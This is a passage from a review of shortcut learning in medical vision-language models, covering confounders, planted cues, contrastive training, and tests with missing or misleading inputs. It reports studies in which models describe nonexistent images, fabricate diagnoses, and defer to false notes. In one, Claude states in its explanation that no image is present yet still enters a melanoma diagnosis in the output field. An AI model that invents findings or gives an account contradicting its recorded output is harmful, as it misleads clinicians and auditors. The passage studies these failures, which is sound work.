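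Agreement between modalities does not by itself protect against shortcut learning. In co-training, a model for each modality learns partly from the other's predictions on unlabelled cases. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) finds that the benefit is greatest when the modalities agree and are independent. A shared cue increases agreement by making the modalities dependent. In the pneumonia example, the two readings agree for 68% of patients, but they would agree for only 56% if they were equally accurate about pneumonia and conditionally independent.

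### Enrolment shortcuts and DISCERN

In *DISCERN*, Zhu and colleagues analyse how this problem arises from which patients enter a dataset. Hippocampus size on a brain scan and memory test scores both vary with age, even in healthy people. If a study enrols older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it, both modalities will contain the same age-related shortcut. The scan and the memory test may then agree because the patient is old, and their agreement will be misleading in a study with a different age mix.

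A simplified version can be solved exactly. Let the disease state *S* and a background factor *B*, such as age group, each be +1 or −1. They are unrelated in the population, but the original study enrols people so that *B* equals *S* for 90% of participants. A rule that predicts *S* from *B* alone is wrong for 10% of participants in that study, and for 90% in a new study where *B* equals *S* for only 10%.

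We can now add a physiological measurement, *D* = *S* + *B* + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting *B* leaves *S* plus noise, and the sign of the result predicts *S*. This rule fails only when the noise exceeds 1 (two standard deviations) in the wrong direction, so its error rate is 0.023 in both studies. The rule still uses age, but only to interpret the measurement, much as a radiologist uses the word "portable" when judging the size of the heart.

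*DISCERN* tries to make this correction without being told which variables are background factors or which patients have the disease. It compares the estimated disease states across several cohorts and finds the directions in which the patients in each state differ from one cohort to another. These directions define a selection statistic, *U*. The evidence for state *s* over a baseline state 0, given all the underlying variables *z*, is then:

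log [*p*(*z* | *s*) / *p*(*z* | 0)] − log [*p*(*U* | *s*) / *p*(*U* | 0)]

The first term is the ordinary log likelihood ratio, and the second removes the part that enrolment could have created.

The proof that this works depends on strong assumptions. Each disease state must follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in a common set of underlying variables, with the same spread and correlations in every cohort. There must be at least three source cohorts with different enrolment, and some feature must allow the states to be matched between cohorts, such as a distinct pattern of correlations for each state. Enrolment at the new hospital may shift patients only in directions that the source cohorts already reveal. The proof also assumes that scanners, laboratory methods and other aspects of measurement stay the same, so it does not cover the bedside machine's effect on the film.

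Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated patients, giving it the true underlying variables. The table shows how well it identified the disease state in the simpler of two simulations.

| Enrolment in the new cohort | AUC without the correction | AUC with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.839 | 0.884 |
| No link between background and disease | 0.771 | 0.880 |
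| Link reversed | 0.043 | 0.883 |
| Link strengthened | 0.995 | 0.880 |

In the other simulation, where the disease also changed the relations between variables, the correction raised the AUC under reversed enrolment from 0.265 to 0.825. Correcting for a random direction gave little benefit in a separate experiment, so the gain came from finding the right direction. When enrolment strengthens the familiar link, the correction makes predictions worse because it removes a useful shortcut, as the last row of the table shows.

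The method failed when it had to learn the underlying variables from the simulated modalities. Under reversed enrolment, its AUC for the disease state was 0.118 in the simpler simulation and 0.306 in the other. Separate tests showed that the learned representation still contained most of the information about the disease, apparently in a form that did not fit the method's assumptions. Even when the method was given the true variables, identifying the disease state better barely improved its prediction of the recorded outcome (0.780 against 0.779 in the simpler simulation).

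The gains on real intensive-care records, described earlier, are more encouraging, and most of them came from the correction. When trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, the full method predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.818, compared with 0.788 for the same architecture without the correction. When trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU, the AUCs were 0.812 and 0.782. An existing training method with a different network did about as well when tested on MIMIC-IV (0.820) but worse on eICU (0.790).

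The researchers call the comparison exploratory because these databases differ in measurement as well as enrolment, which violates the conditions of the proof, and because they had inspected some of the test cohorts during earlier development. The comparison also cannot establish that the correction removed an enrolment shortcut, since nobody knows the true shortcut in either database. In an exploratory test that included brain scans, an earlier version of the method classified Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment and normal cognition in patients older than those in its training data. It did worse than a standard model that combined the inputs, with an AUC of 0.711 compared with 0.738.

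## Controlled experiments on training: planted cues and learning from paired text

Researchers rarely know which shortcuts a hospital's data contain, so they cannot easily tell whether a training method has removed them. Some have therefore planted a cue in the data, chosen how strongly it predicts the answer, and measured how much the trained model relies on it. Most of these experiments put the cue only in the image.

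### Marks on chest X-rays

In 2022, Palepu and Beam used planted marks to test their idea that learning from reports makes a model less dependent on shortcut cues. They assigned a different symbol to each of five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and stamped the symbols onto the films in the training set. About 81% of films got symbols for the conditions the patient had, 9% got symbols for those the patient didn't have, and 10% got none.

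The researchers trained one network on labelled films and another, with the same type of image encoder, on unlabelled films paired with reports. The second network classified a film by comparing the film's representation with the average representation of 50 reports that described only the condition in question. The researchers then trained both networks further on about 2,200 labelled films without symbols.

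The test set was 234 films that three radiologists had labelled. In one version, the symbol for a condition appeared on every film that showed the condition, and in another it appeared on every film that did not.

| Network trained on marked films | AUC, no symbols | AUC, symbols on sick patients | AUC, symbols on healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
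| Labels, then unmarked films | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, then unmarked films | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

On films without symbols, the label-trained network did as well as one trained without symbols (0.872 against 0.866), so it had evidently learned real signs of disease. But when a film had a symbol, the network relied on the symbol and ignored those signs almost completely. A test at a hospital without the symbols would not have revealed this.

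The network trained on reports also relied heavily on the symbols at first. Its advantage became large only after the further training, and even then its AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.819 for a report-trained network that had never seen the symbols.

Some of that advantage may not come from the reports. During the further training, the label-trained network kept its final layer, which already linked symbols to conditions, and training on unmarked films would have done little to weaken that link. The report-trained network got a new final layer, trained only on unmarked films. Giving both networks a new final layer would have been a fairer test. The report-trained network had also learned to match two altered copies of each film, which could have changed its image encoder regardless of the text.

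### What contrastive training rewards

Palepu and Beam trained on film–report pairs with a contrastive method, like that of ConVIRT. In each step, the computer takes a batch of 32 pairs and calculates the similarity *s* between the representations of each film and each report, 1,024 values in all. In the usual version of the method, the probability that film *i* belongs to report *j* is

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(*s<sub>ij</sub>* / *τ*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*s<sub>ik</sub>* / *τ*)

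where *τ* is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss for a film is −ln *p*(*i* | *i*), which is small when the film's own report gets a high probability. The computer adjusts the encoders to reduce the average loss, then takes another batch.

An encoder that guesses gives every report a probability of 1/32, for a loss of ln 32 = 3.47. Suppose that 8 of the 32 reports contain the word "portable". An image encoder that recognises only bedside films can narrow the possible matches to 8 reports for each bedside film and 24 for every other film. The average loss falls by 0.56, to (8/32) ln 8 + (24/32) ln 24 = 2.90, so training reinforces the cue. A scanner trace that is unrelated to anything in the reports does not lower the loss, so an encoder may ignore it.

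The planted symbols were an intermediate case because no report mentioned them, but they predicted what the reports described. If half the reports in the batch describe fluid around the lungs and a symbol agrees with the report for 90% of films, recognising the symbol reduces the loss by 0.37. A cue that the text never mentions can therefore still help match films with reports, which may explain why the report-trained network learned the symbols at all.

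The same symbol would matter more in training on labels. There, guessing gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.69, and the symbol lowers that by 0.37, more than half. In the matching task, guessing gives a loss of 3.47 and the symbol removes only about a tenth of it, which leaves the encoder much else to learn from the reports. This fits Palepu and Beam's explanation that a detailed report dilutes the association between a mark and a simple yes-or-no label.

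However, contrastive training does not penalise an encoder for keeping a useless trace. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 encoders for everyday photographs. Those trained on images and captions generally held the clearest traces of how a photograph had been taken and processed, although captions seldom mention these details. A simple classifier could recover the level of file compression, sharpening or resizing from some of these encoders with more than 80% accuracy. For one of them, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with at most 58.3% for the encoders trained without text.

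Ramos and colleagues suspect that the cause is weak image augmentation. Augmentation randomly alters images during training so that an encoder learns to disregard such differences. If so, a developer cannot rely on reports that don't mention the scanner to remove its signature, and may need to vary the images as well.

### Drains and scanners in MedCLIP

MedCLIP is a chest X-ray model that learned to give similar representations to films and reports that share medical concepts, even when they are not an exact pair. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for traces of chest drains and scanners at successive depths of the model's image encoder.

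The researchers froze the encoder and attached 17 probes, simple classifiers that each predict a disease from the output of one stage. They then tracked each probe's confidence, defined as how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. In an earlier experiment with planted cues, Boland and colleagues had found that noise spread across an image affected the early layers of a network, while a small red square affected the later ones. A drain should therefore affect the later layers, and scanner noise the early ones.

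For pneumothorax in the NIH archive, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of 16 stages and then rose, most of all for patients with the disease. Among patients without the disease, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a localised shortcut. But confidence also rose for patients who had a pneumothorax and no drain, so the late rise may partly reflect recognition of the disease itself. The measure also does not include direction, so it cannot be used to tell whether drains shifted the probes' predictions towards the wrong answer.

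The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner's team found in a label-trained network, but the two are hard to compare because Pedersen and colleagues appear to have compared sick and healthy patients within each group. If everyone in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help rank them, so even a model that relied on drains could have a small gap. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) had earlier found that six models of this type all did worse on films without drains.

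The evidence on scanners is weaker. In the Spanish PadChest archive, confidence for pneumothorax rose at the third stage, as expected for a diffuse cue. But only 4 test patients with the disease had been imaged on one of the two makes of scanner, and that scanner's films also had a letter "R" in the corner. For an enlarged heart, which had far more cases, the curves showed no sign of a scanner shortcut. Some labels were also wrong. Of five films the researchers examined from the NIH archive, three had a drain but were labelled as having none.

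### Whether biases compound

Mehda, Oishi and colleagues are more pessimistic about paired training than Palepu and Beam. In *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026), they argue that biases in the image and text encoders can interact and compound where training aligns the two. They are mainly concerned with unequal performance between patient groups, but the argument would apply equally to biases tied to a scanner or a ward.

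Mehda and colleagues describe how the training loss treats every other report in the batch as a wrong match, even if it describes the same disease, and so pushes the representations of similar patients apart. They say this affects minority patients most, because software that shortens long notes omits important details from theirs more often. They also cite evidence that race and sex remain detectable in the representations after developers remove explicit mentions from the text.

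Their article is a narrative review with no experiments of its own. The studies it cites support parts of its argument, such as the claim that the representations contain demographic information. Testing whether biases compound would require comparing a bias in one encoder with the same bias in both, and none of the studies it describes makes that comparison.

The review's most practical claim is that further training does not remove these biases, so developers must deal with them during the original training. The review calls this a "strong hypothesis" but treats it as established in its conclusion. The claim is based largely on *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, in which Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four types of model on X-rays balanced by age and sex. Accuracy rose with every method, but for one version of MedCLIP, the average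 difference between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates grew from 2.3% to 6.8%.

For another model, GLoRIA, that difference fell from 2.9% to 1.4%, which the review does not mention. The test set also had only about 240 films across six conditions, or roughly 20 per condition for each sex, so a single film could change a true-positive rate by five percentage points. Sun and colleagues themselves conclude that the effect of fine-tuning depends mainly on the model. Palepu and Beam's results also count against a general rule, since further training on unmarked films greatly reduced their report-trained network's reliance on the symbols. However, a planted symbol may be easier to unlearn than a patient's sex.

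### The same cue in the image and the text

The closest experiment to a direct test comes from outside medicine. Bleeker and colleagues added a number, unrelated to the content, to everyday photographs and their captions. It appeared as handwritten digits across the top of the photograph and as extra characters at the end of the caption. They then trained two models to match photographs with captions: CLIP, which had already been trained on a very large collection, and VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch.

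When only the photographs or only the captions had numbers, CLIP did as well as before and VSE++ did at most slightly worse. A number in only one modality does not help with matching, so the models made little use of it. This is cleaner evidence for Palepu and Beam's idea than their own experiment, because the numbers were unrelated to the content of the other modality.

Both models matched photographs to their captions perfectly when each photograph shared a unique number with its captions. The table shows how the same models scored when the researchers tested them without the numbers. The score adds six percentages for how often the right match was among the top 1, 5 or 10 results, searching from photograph to caption and from caption to photograph, so its maximum is 600.

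| Model and collection | Trained without numbers | Trained with shared numbers |
|---|---|---|
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |

VSE++ had learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP did worse than it had before the researchers trained it on these collections, so the shared cue had displaced some of its earlier knowledge.

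The researchers also varied the cue's strength by drawing the numbers from different ranges. With a larger range, the number helped more to identify a pair, and the models performed worse without it. A constant number did not harm CLIP. The word "portable" would be near the weak end of this scale, because if a quarter of reports contain it, it supplies about 0.8 bits of information, and picking out one pair in a batch of 32 takes 5 bits.

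Two remedies helped, but neither restored the original scores. Requiring the model to reconstruct the meaning of each caption raised VSE++'s score on Flickr30k from 3.4 to 274.6. Perturbing the features the model was relying on raised CLIP's score from 436.7 to 495.2, also on Flickr30k, but did not improve VSE++'s score.

These results show that a meaningless cue can be harmless when it appears in only one modality but very damaging when it appears in both. However, the task was to match pairs, and the number identified each pair, much as a patient's record number would. A medical shortcut predicts a diagnosis, so a model can use it even when it appears in only one modality.

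In the missing experiment, researchers would create two cues for a diagnosis, such as a mark on the film and a neutral phrase in the note, and set how strongly each is linked to the disease. They would train four versions of a fused model, with cues in the film, the note, both or neither, and test them all on patients for whom the link is reversed. If the version with both cues did worse than either version with one, the second modality would have strengthened the shortcut. Researchers could then add real symptoms to the notes in varying amounts to measure how much this information weakens the shortcut.

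Published experiments of this kind are hard to find in medicine. The reversed-enrolment simulation in *DISCERN* is related, but its patients and measurements were artificial. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, paired real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs that suggest the same disease, but they used genuine signs of disease and tested models that were already trained. The evidence on whether a shared cue does more damage than a single one in a trained diagnostic model is therefore still largely theoretical.

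### Separating the disease from a known confounder

Methods for removing a planted or deliberately strengthened cue have been tested more thoroughly, but again only on images. Müller and Berens compared several on three tasks, each with a different confounder: sorting handwritten digits (line thickness), detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays (the patient's sex), and detecting drusen, or deposits under the retina, on eye scans (a planted artefact that imitates scanner noise).

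In the main experiment, the confounder agreed with the label in 95% of training images and disagreed with it in 95% of test images. The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which shows the model the rare combinations of confounder and label more often. In adversarial training, a second classifier learns to predict the confounder from the encoder's representation, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

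The other methods divide the representation into one part for the disease, *z*₁, and one for the confounder, *z*₂. Training minimises the prediction error plus *λD*(*z*₁, *z*₂), where *D* measures the statistical dependence between the parts and *λ* is the weight given to that dependence. *D* can be distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent, or mutual information, which another network has to estimate.

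The table gives the AUC on the reversed test images. It also gives the accuracy with which a simple classifier could recover the confounder from the part of the representation meant for the disease, where 50% is guessing. (Adversarial training uses one undivided representation.)

| Method | X-rays: AUC | X-rays: sex recovered | Eye scans: AUC | Eye scans: artefact recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
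| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

Rebalancing alone achieved most of the improvement, and its AUC on the X-rays was almost equal to the best. As in the photoacoustic study by Bender's team, balancing the data made the cue much less useful without hiding it. The two best methods also made the cue hard to recover, which might matter if someone later trains a new classifier on the same representation, using data in which the cue is informative again.

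Training on the X-rays took 52 minutes with mutual information and 3 minutes with distance correlation and rebalancing. The shorter training time makes distance correlation with rebalancing more practical.

The cue strength at which the methods began to help differed between tasks. On the eye scans, clear benefits began when the confounder agreed with the label for about 90% of images, and at 98% the best methods raised the AUC by 0.4 to 0.5. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85% agreement. Developers therefore have no general threshold below which they can ignore a confounder.

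All these methods require the confounder to be known for every training image, and the benchmark dealt with only one confounder at a time. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another shortcut when the first is removed. In a fused model, the replacement could be the same cue in the other modality. For example, removing a patient's sex from the image representation would achieve little if the note began with "68-year-old man".

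### Training each modality to work alone

*UniMod*'s developers removed one input from finished models to test whether separate training targets for image and text had made each input useful on its own. The table compares the glaucoma results with those from ordinary fine-tuning and from models that only ever received one input.

| Input at test time | Ordinary fine-tuning | *UniMod* | Model trained on that input alone |
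|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and note | 0.716 | 0.850 | – |
| Note | 0.703 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| Photograph | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.734 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the combined model did worse than a model trained on the notes alone, which is consistent with the theory of modality competition. *UniMod* did about as well with each single input as a model trained only on that input, and better with both. Its training therefore preserved the useful information in each modality, but did not make the image encoder better than ordinary image-only training would have.

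The contrast was greater for fluid around the lungs. Without the report, the ordinary combined model had an AUC of 0.33, while a model trained on the images alone reached 0.909. *UniMod* narrowed the gap between text-only and image-only AUCs from 0.58 to 0.06. The ordinary model may have failed partly because its training never included cases with a missing input.

The developers had first tried to remove the answers from the text. The word "glaucoma" appeared in 98.6% of the eye clinic's notes, so they deleted it along with related diagnoses, drugs and operations. For the X-rays, they deleted every sentence that mentioned fluid around the lungs, but the remaining text alone still gave an AUC of 0.961. *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* gives a higher text-only figure, 0.9955, for a range of chest conditions, and cautions that overlap between the reports and the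 labels may explain part of it.

*UniMod* notes that removing an input shows which modality a prediction depends on, but not which cues within it are spurious. Finding out whether the stronger image encoder had learned the optic disc or the camera would require test images in which the camera no longer predicts the disease.

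## Tests of vision-language models with missing or misleading input

*UniMod*'s developers could train the same model in several ways and compare the results. Outside researchers cannot retrain commercial vision-language models and rarely know what data they were trained on, so they change the input instead. Some remove the image to see how many questions a model can still answer from the text. Others pair an image with false text to see whether the model's answer follows the image or the text.

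### Case challenges without the image

The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge is a quiz in which readers see a medical image and choose one of five answers. Some questions include a patient's history, while others ask only for the diagnosis. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested several models on 945 of these cases. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo, answered 63% correctly with image and text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone. People who took the quiz averaged 49%.

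When the researchers sorted the cases into ten groups by word count, the models' accuracy rose by about 9% to 12%, in relative terms, with each step to a wordier group. In the group with the least text, GPT-4V Turbo did no better with the text than without it, and worse than the people. In the group with the most text, it did just as well without the image as with it. People did not score higher on cases with longer text. Images also did not improve GPT-4V Turbo's diagnoses in 69 much longer NEJM cases with detailed histories.

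Newer models score higher, but images still improve their accuracy only modestly. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 743 NEJM cases and 1,141 *JAMA* cases. They also identified 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. In their preprint, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, GPT-5's accuracy on the NEJM cases fell from 80.9% to 67.6% without images. The table gives accuracy with and without images for four of the models.

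| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% / 68% | 87% / 83% | 66% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 65% | 85% / 75% | 67% / 37% |
| o3 | 81% / 67% | 85% / 83% | 62% / 38% |
| GPT-4o | 67% / 37% | 70% / 69% | 46% / 3% |

Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that the text alone was enough to answer most JAMA questions. A good doctor would also use a history that settles the diagnosis. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read images, but it does not show that the model reasons badly.

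The researchers had excluded questions with textual clues, so good use of the history cannot explain the results on the 175 questions. Without the images, GPT-5 answered 66 correctly (37.7%), while random guessing would give about 35. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer, which counts as an error in this test even though it is the most sensible response to a missing image.

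### Memory, answer options and guessing

The models may have seen the quiz during training, since many of the cases are public. Buckley and colleagues tested this by comparing cases published before and after GPT-4V's training data ended. The model answered 79% of 273 earlier cases correctly and 89% of 35 later ones, so they found no sign that memorisation had inflated its score. But the later sample is small, and newer cases tend to have longer text, which could help the model enough to hide the effect of memorisation.

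To test the role of the answer options, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong ones in their 175 questions, one at a time, with irrelevant options from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is chance. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9% because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

This does not show whether the models had memorised the cases. If the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", the list of options may be the only way for a model to recognise a case from its training data. A model could also infer the answer from the list, for instance by choosing the diagnosis that has most in common with the others. Replacing the wrong options would stop both methods from working.

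A model can learn such patterns without having seen the test questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading image-reading models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model predates the benchmark by a year, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The trained model had probably learned regularities in how people or software write the questions. The result discredits the benchmark as a measure of image reading but does not show that the other models exploit the same regularities.

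Asadi and colleagues also removed images from six medical and general benchmarks. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with the medical benchmarks near the top of the range. On three of these benchmarks, GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. An auditor who uses such a prompt may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

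Asadi and colleagues propose to clean a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the tested models can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On one of them, about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The filter deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck as well as those with genuine text clues, and it keeps questions whose wording leads every model to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

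On medical exam questions, the question text also tends to help models more than the image does. Wang and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model only the answer options, and it scored 31.4%. Adding the question text raised the score by 25.2 percentage points, while adding the image without the text raised it by 16.5. With the options, text and image together, the model scored 68.0%, so the image did contribute. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), most models also did better without the image than without the question text.

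### Diagnoses with no image attached

Multiple-choice tests push a model to answer, but in ordinary use a model could respond that an image is missing and request it. Asadi and colleagues gave models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 open questions about nonexistent images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) examined how the description of the patient affects such invented diagnoses. The prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a "skin mole". Vohra varied the patient's age, sex and race in 12 combinations and collected 100 responses for each, from three models.

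GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination and every type of image. When the missing image was a chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man or woman, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of responses. Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined to give a diagnosis, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94% of responses for a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole". When Vohra changed the phrase to "skin lesion", Claude declined every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a diagnosis in at most 3% of responses for any combination.

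In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the written explanation that there was no image but still entered a diagnosis in the diagnosis field. A hospital system that reads only that field would record the diagnosis, even though an auditor who reads only the explanation would count the response as a refusal.

Melanoma is more common in older white people and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models may have been using real differences in prevalence. Vohra could not distinguish this from bias. Either way, the diagnoses came from the text, and a reader could mistake them for image findings. The false statement about an attachment may also have made the models more likely to answer.

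### Misleading text

Tests with false text keep the image and measure whether the model abandons its image-based answer. Buckley and colleagues retested GPT-4V Turbo on the 348 cases it had answered correctly from the image alone. When they added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the suggested diagnosis in 68% of cases. With a made-up patient history that fitted a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

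Accuracy started at 100% only because the researchers selected cases that the model had got right. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If the model either recognised an image or guessed at random among five options, its overall accuracy of 37% implies that about two in five of its correct answers were guesses, which any new text could easily change. But lucky guesses alone cannot explain a fall to 6.8%, so the false histories must also have overturned many answers that the model had based on the image.

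Changing an answer because of the history can be correct reasoning. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common, the image favours the first with a likelihood ratio of 5, and the history favours the second with a ratio of 20. The second diagnosis is then four times as likely as the first. A doctor who received one of the false histories might reasonably change the diagnosis too, unless the image was unmistakable. GPT-4V Turbo failed more clearly when it followed the false history despite an obvious sign in the image, or reinterpreted the image to fit.

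#### Swapping text and images between patients

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) introduced Selective Modality Shifting in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*. The method uses real text rather than invented text. For a patient with a disease, it replaces either the text or the image with one from a patient without the disease, or the reverse. The researchers tested six openly available models this way, using 10,000 chest X-rays with reports and about 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes.

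The negative flip rate is the share of all cases in which a correct answer became wrong after a text or image swap. For Qwen-2 VL, swapping the chest X-ray text gave a rate above 0.75. Swapping the images had little effect. The models also tended to be overconfident in their wrong answers after a text swap.

In both tests, the correct answer is the one that fits the input that was not swapped. A model that always followed the text would therefore fail nearly every text swap and pass nearly every image swap.

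The text paired with the chest X-rays was the radiologist's own report, which often states whether the film is normal. It is sensible for a model that reads films poorly to rely on the report more than on the image. The eye clinic's notes are closer to the text a model might receive before anyone has interpreted the image. The method also cannot show how often an answer would change after a swap between patients with the same label, because all the swaps were between patients with opposite labels. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds other controls, including text-only models.

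#### Comparing false text with false images

Lee and colleagues built MC-CXR to compare the effects of misleading text and images using the same chest X-rays. A radiologist confirmed the main finding on each of 240 X-rays and chose a plausible but wrong alternative. The radiologist then rewrote the reason for the X-ray, the report on an earlier X-ray and a draft note so that each implied the wrong finding, while keeping details such as severity and location. The misleading visual input was an earlier X-ray from another patient that showed the wrong finding, and an arrow pointing at the wrong place.

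Ten models had to choose one of 12 findings. The table covers only films that a model had read correctly without context and averages the results across models. The second column shows how often genuine or accurate context of the same kind changed a correct answer.

| Added context | Answers changed by reliable version | Answers changed by misleading version | Changed answers that matched the false finding |
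|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Draft note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the film | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The answers were unstable even with reliable context, so the misleading content does not account for every change. The difference between the two versions was only 14 percentage points for the reason for the X-ray, compared with 65 for the draft note. But false text also made a particular error more likely. After misleading text, the changed answers matched the false finding far more often than the roughly 9% expected if wrong answers were chosen at random.

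The gap between text and images is harder to interpret. A false note states the wrong finding, but another patient's X-ray can mislead a model towards that finding only if the model recognises it in the image. The models were poor at recognising findings, with accuracy on the original films ranging from 8.3% (chance) to 35.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the false images and the false text for strength. The gap stayed at about 56 points when they excluded the least accurate models, though even the remaining models could not read most of the films.

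The effect of the false draft note also depended on the instructions. On 73 films that GPT-5.5 had read correctly, the note changed 76.7% of answers under the usual prompt. Telling the model that the film was the primary evidence made no clear difference, but telling it to prefer the film when the note disagreed reduced the changes to 41.1%. Lee and colleagues did not test whether that instruction also made the model disregard accurate notes. The main tests required a single-letter answer, and the commercial models ran with minimal reasoning, so the results may understate what the same models can do when given more time to reason.

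#### Care-process cues in the text

The misleading notes in all these tests suggested a wrong disease. None of the tests isolated a care-process cue, such as the word "portable" or the name of a ward. Text dominance means such a cue in a note could override the image, but these tests do not show that this has happened. A care-process cue would probably have a weaker effect than a sentence naming a diagnosis.

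A direct test would keep the film and symptoms fixed and add only "portable film, intensive care" to the note. If the model's estimated probability of pneumonia rose, the cue would be responsible. Vohra's experiment comes closest, because it changed who the patient was without mentioning a disease, but it included no image alongside the text.

### Misleading images

Replacing the image tests whether a model uses it. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that supported an originally incorrect option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to pair familiar images with answers instead of combining image and text.

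The same numbers are also evidence that GPT-5 used the new images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its old answers, at most 17% of which could have been correct after the change. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Any patient history left in the question may also have favoured the original diagnosis.

By late 2026, newer models had replaced all of those tested above. The most recent models in a published test of misleading clinical notes appear to be those Lee's team used in May 2026. Banerjee and colleagues tested the next generation to see whether one image can distort the reading of another. They showed GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 a synthetic photograph of a patient, either alone or with a real chest X-ray.

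Each of the 40 X-rays was paired with two photographs of the same synthetic person. One showed a sign of the disease the X-ray suggested, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox. The other showed a harmless or unrelated feature that looked similar, such as acne. The models were prompted to describe only what was visible in the photograph and to give possible diagnoses separately.

| Model | Missed a sign in a matching photograph: alone / with X-ray | Reported a false sign in a mismatched photograph: alone / with X-ray |
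|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% / 2.5% | 37.5% / 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.5% / 2.5% | 35% / 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.5% / 12.5% | 25% / 45% |

A matching X-ray helped the models notice real signs, but a mismatched one led them to report signs that were not there. For example, GPT-6 Astra described a harmless birthmark as bruising when the X-ray suggested an injury. The increase in false signs was statistically significant for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but not for Gemini 4 Argon.

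The defence that doctors use context is weaker here, because an X-ray can justify a different diagnosis but cannot change whether a photograph shows a blister. Context can still legitimately help to interpret an ambiguous mark, and the researchers chose look-alikes to make the task hard. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the descriptions, and the photographs may contain artefacts that clinicians did not notice.

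These results show that context can still distort what current models report seeing, even when that context is not text. They do not show whether the newest models are less likely to be misled by a false note than GPT-5.5 was.

### Training models to decline

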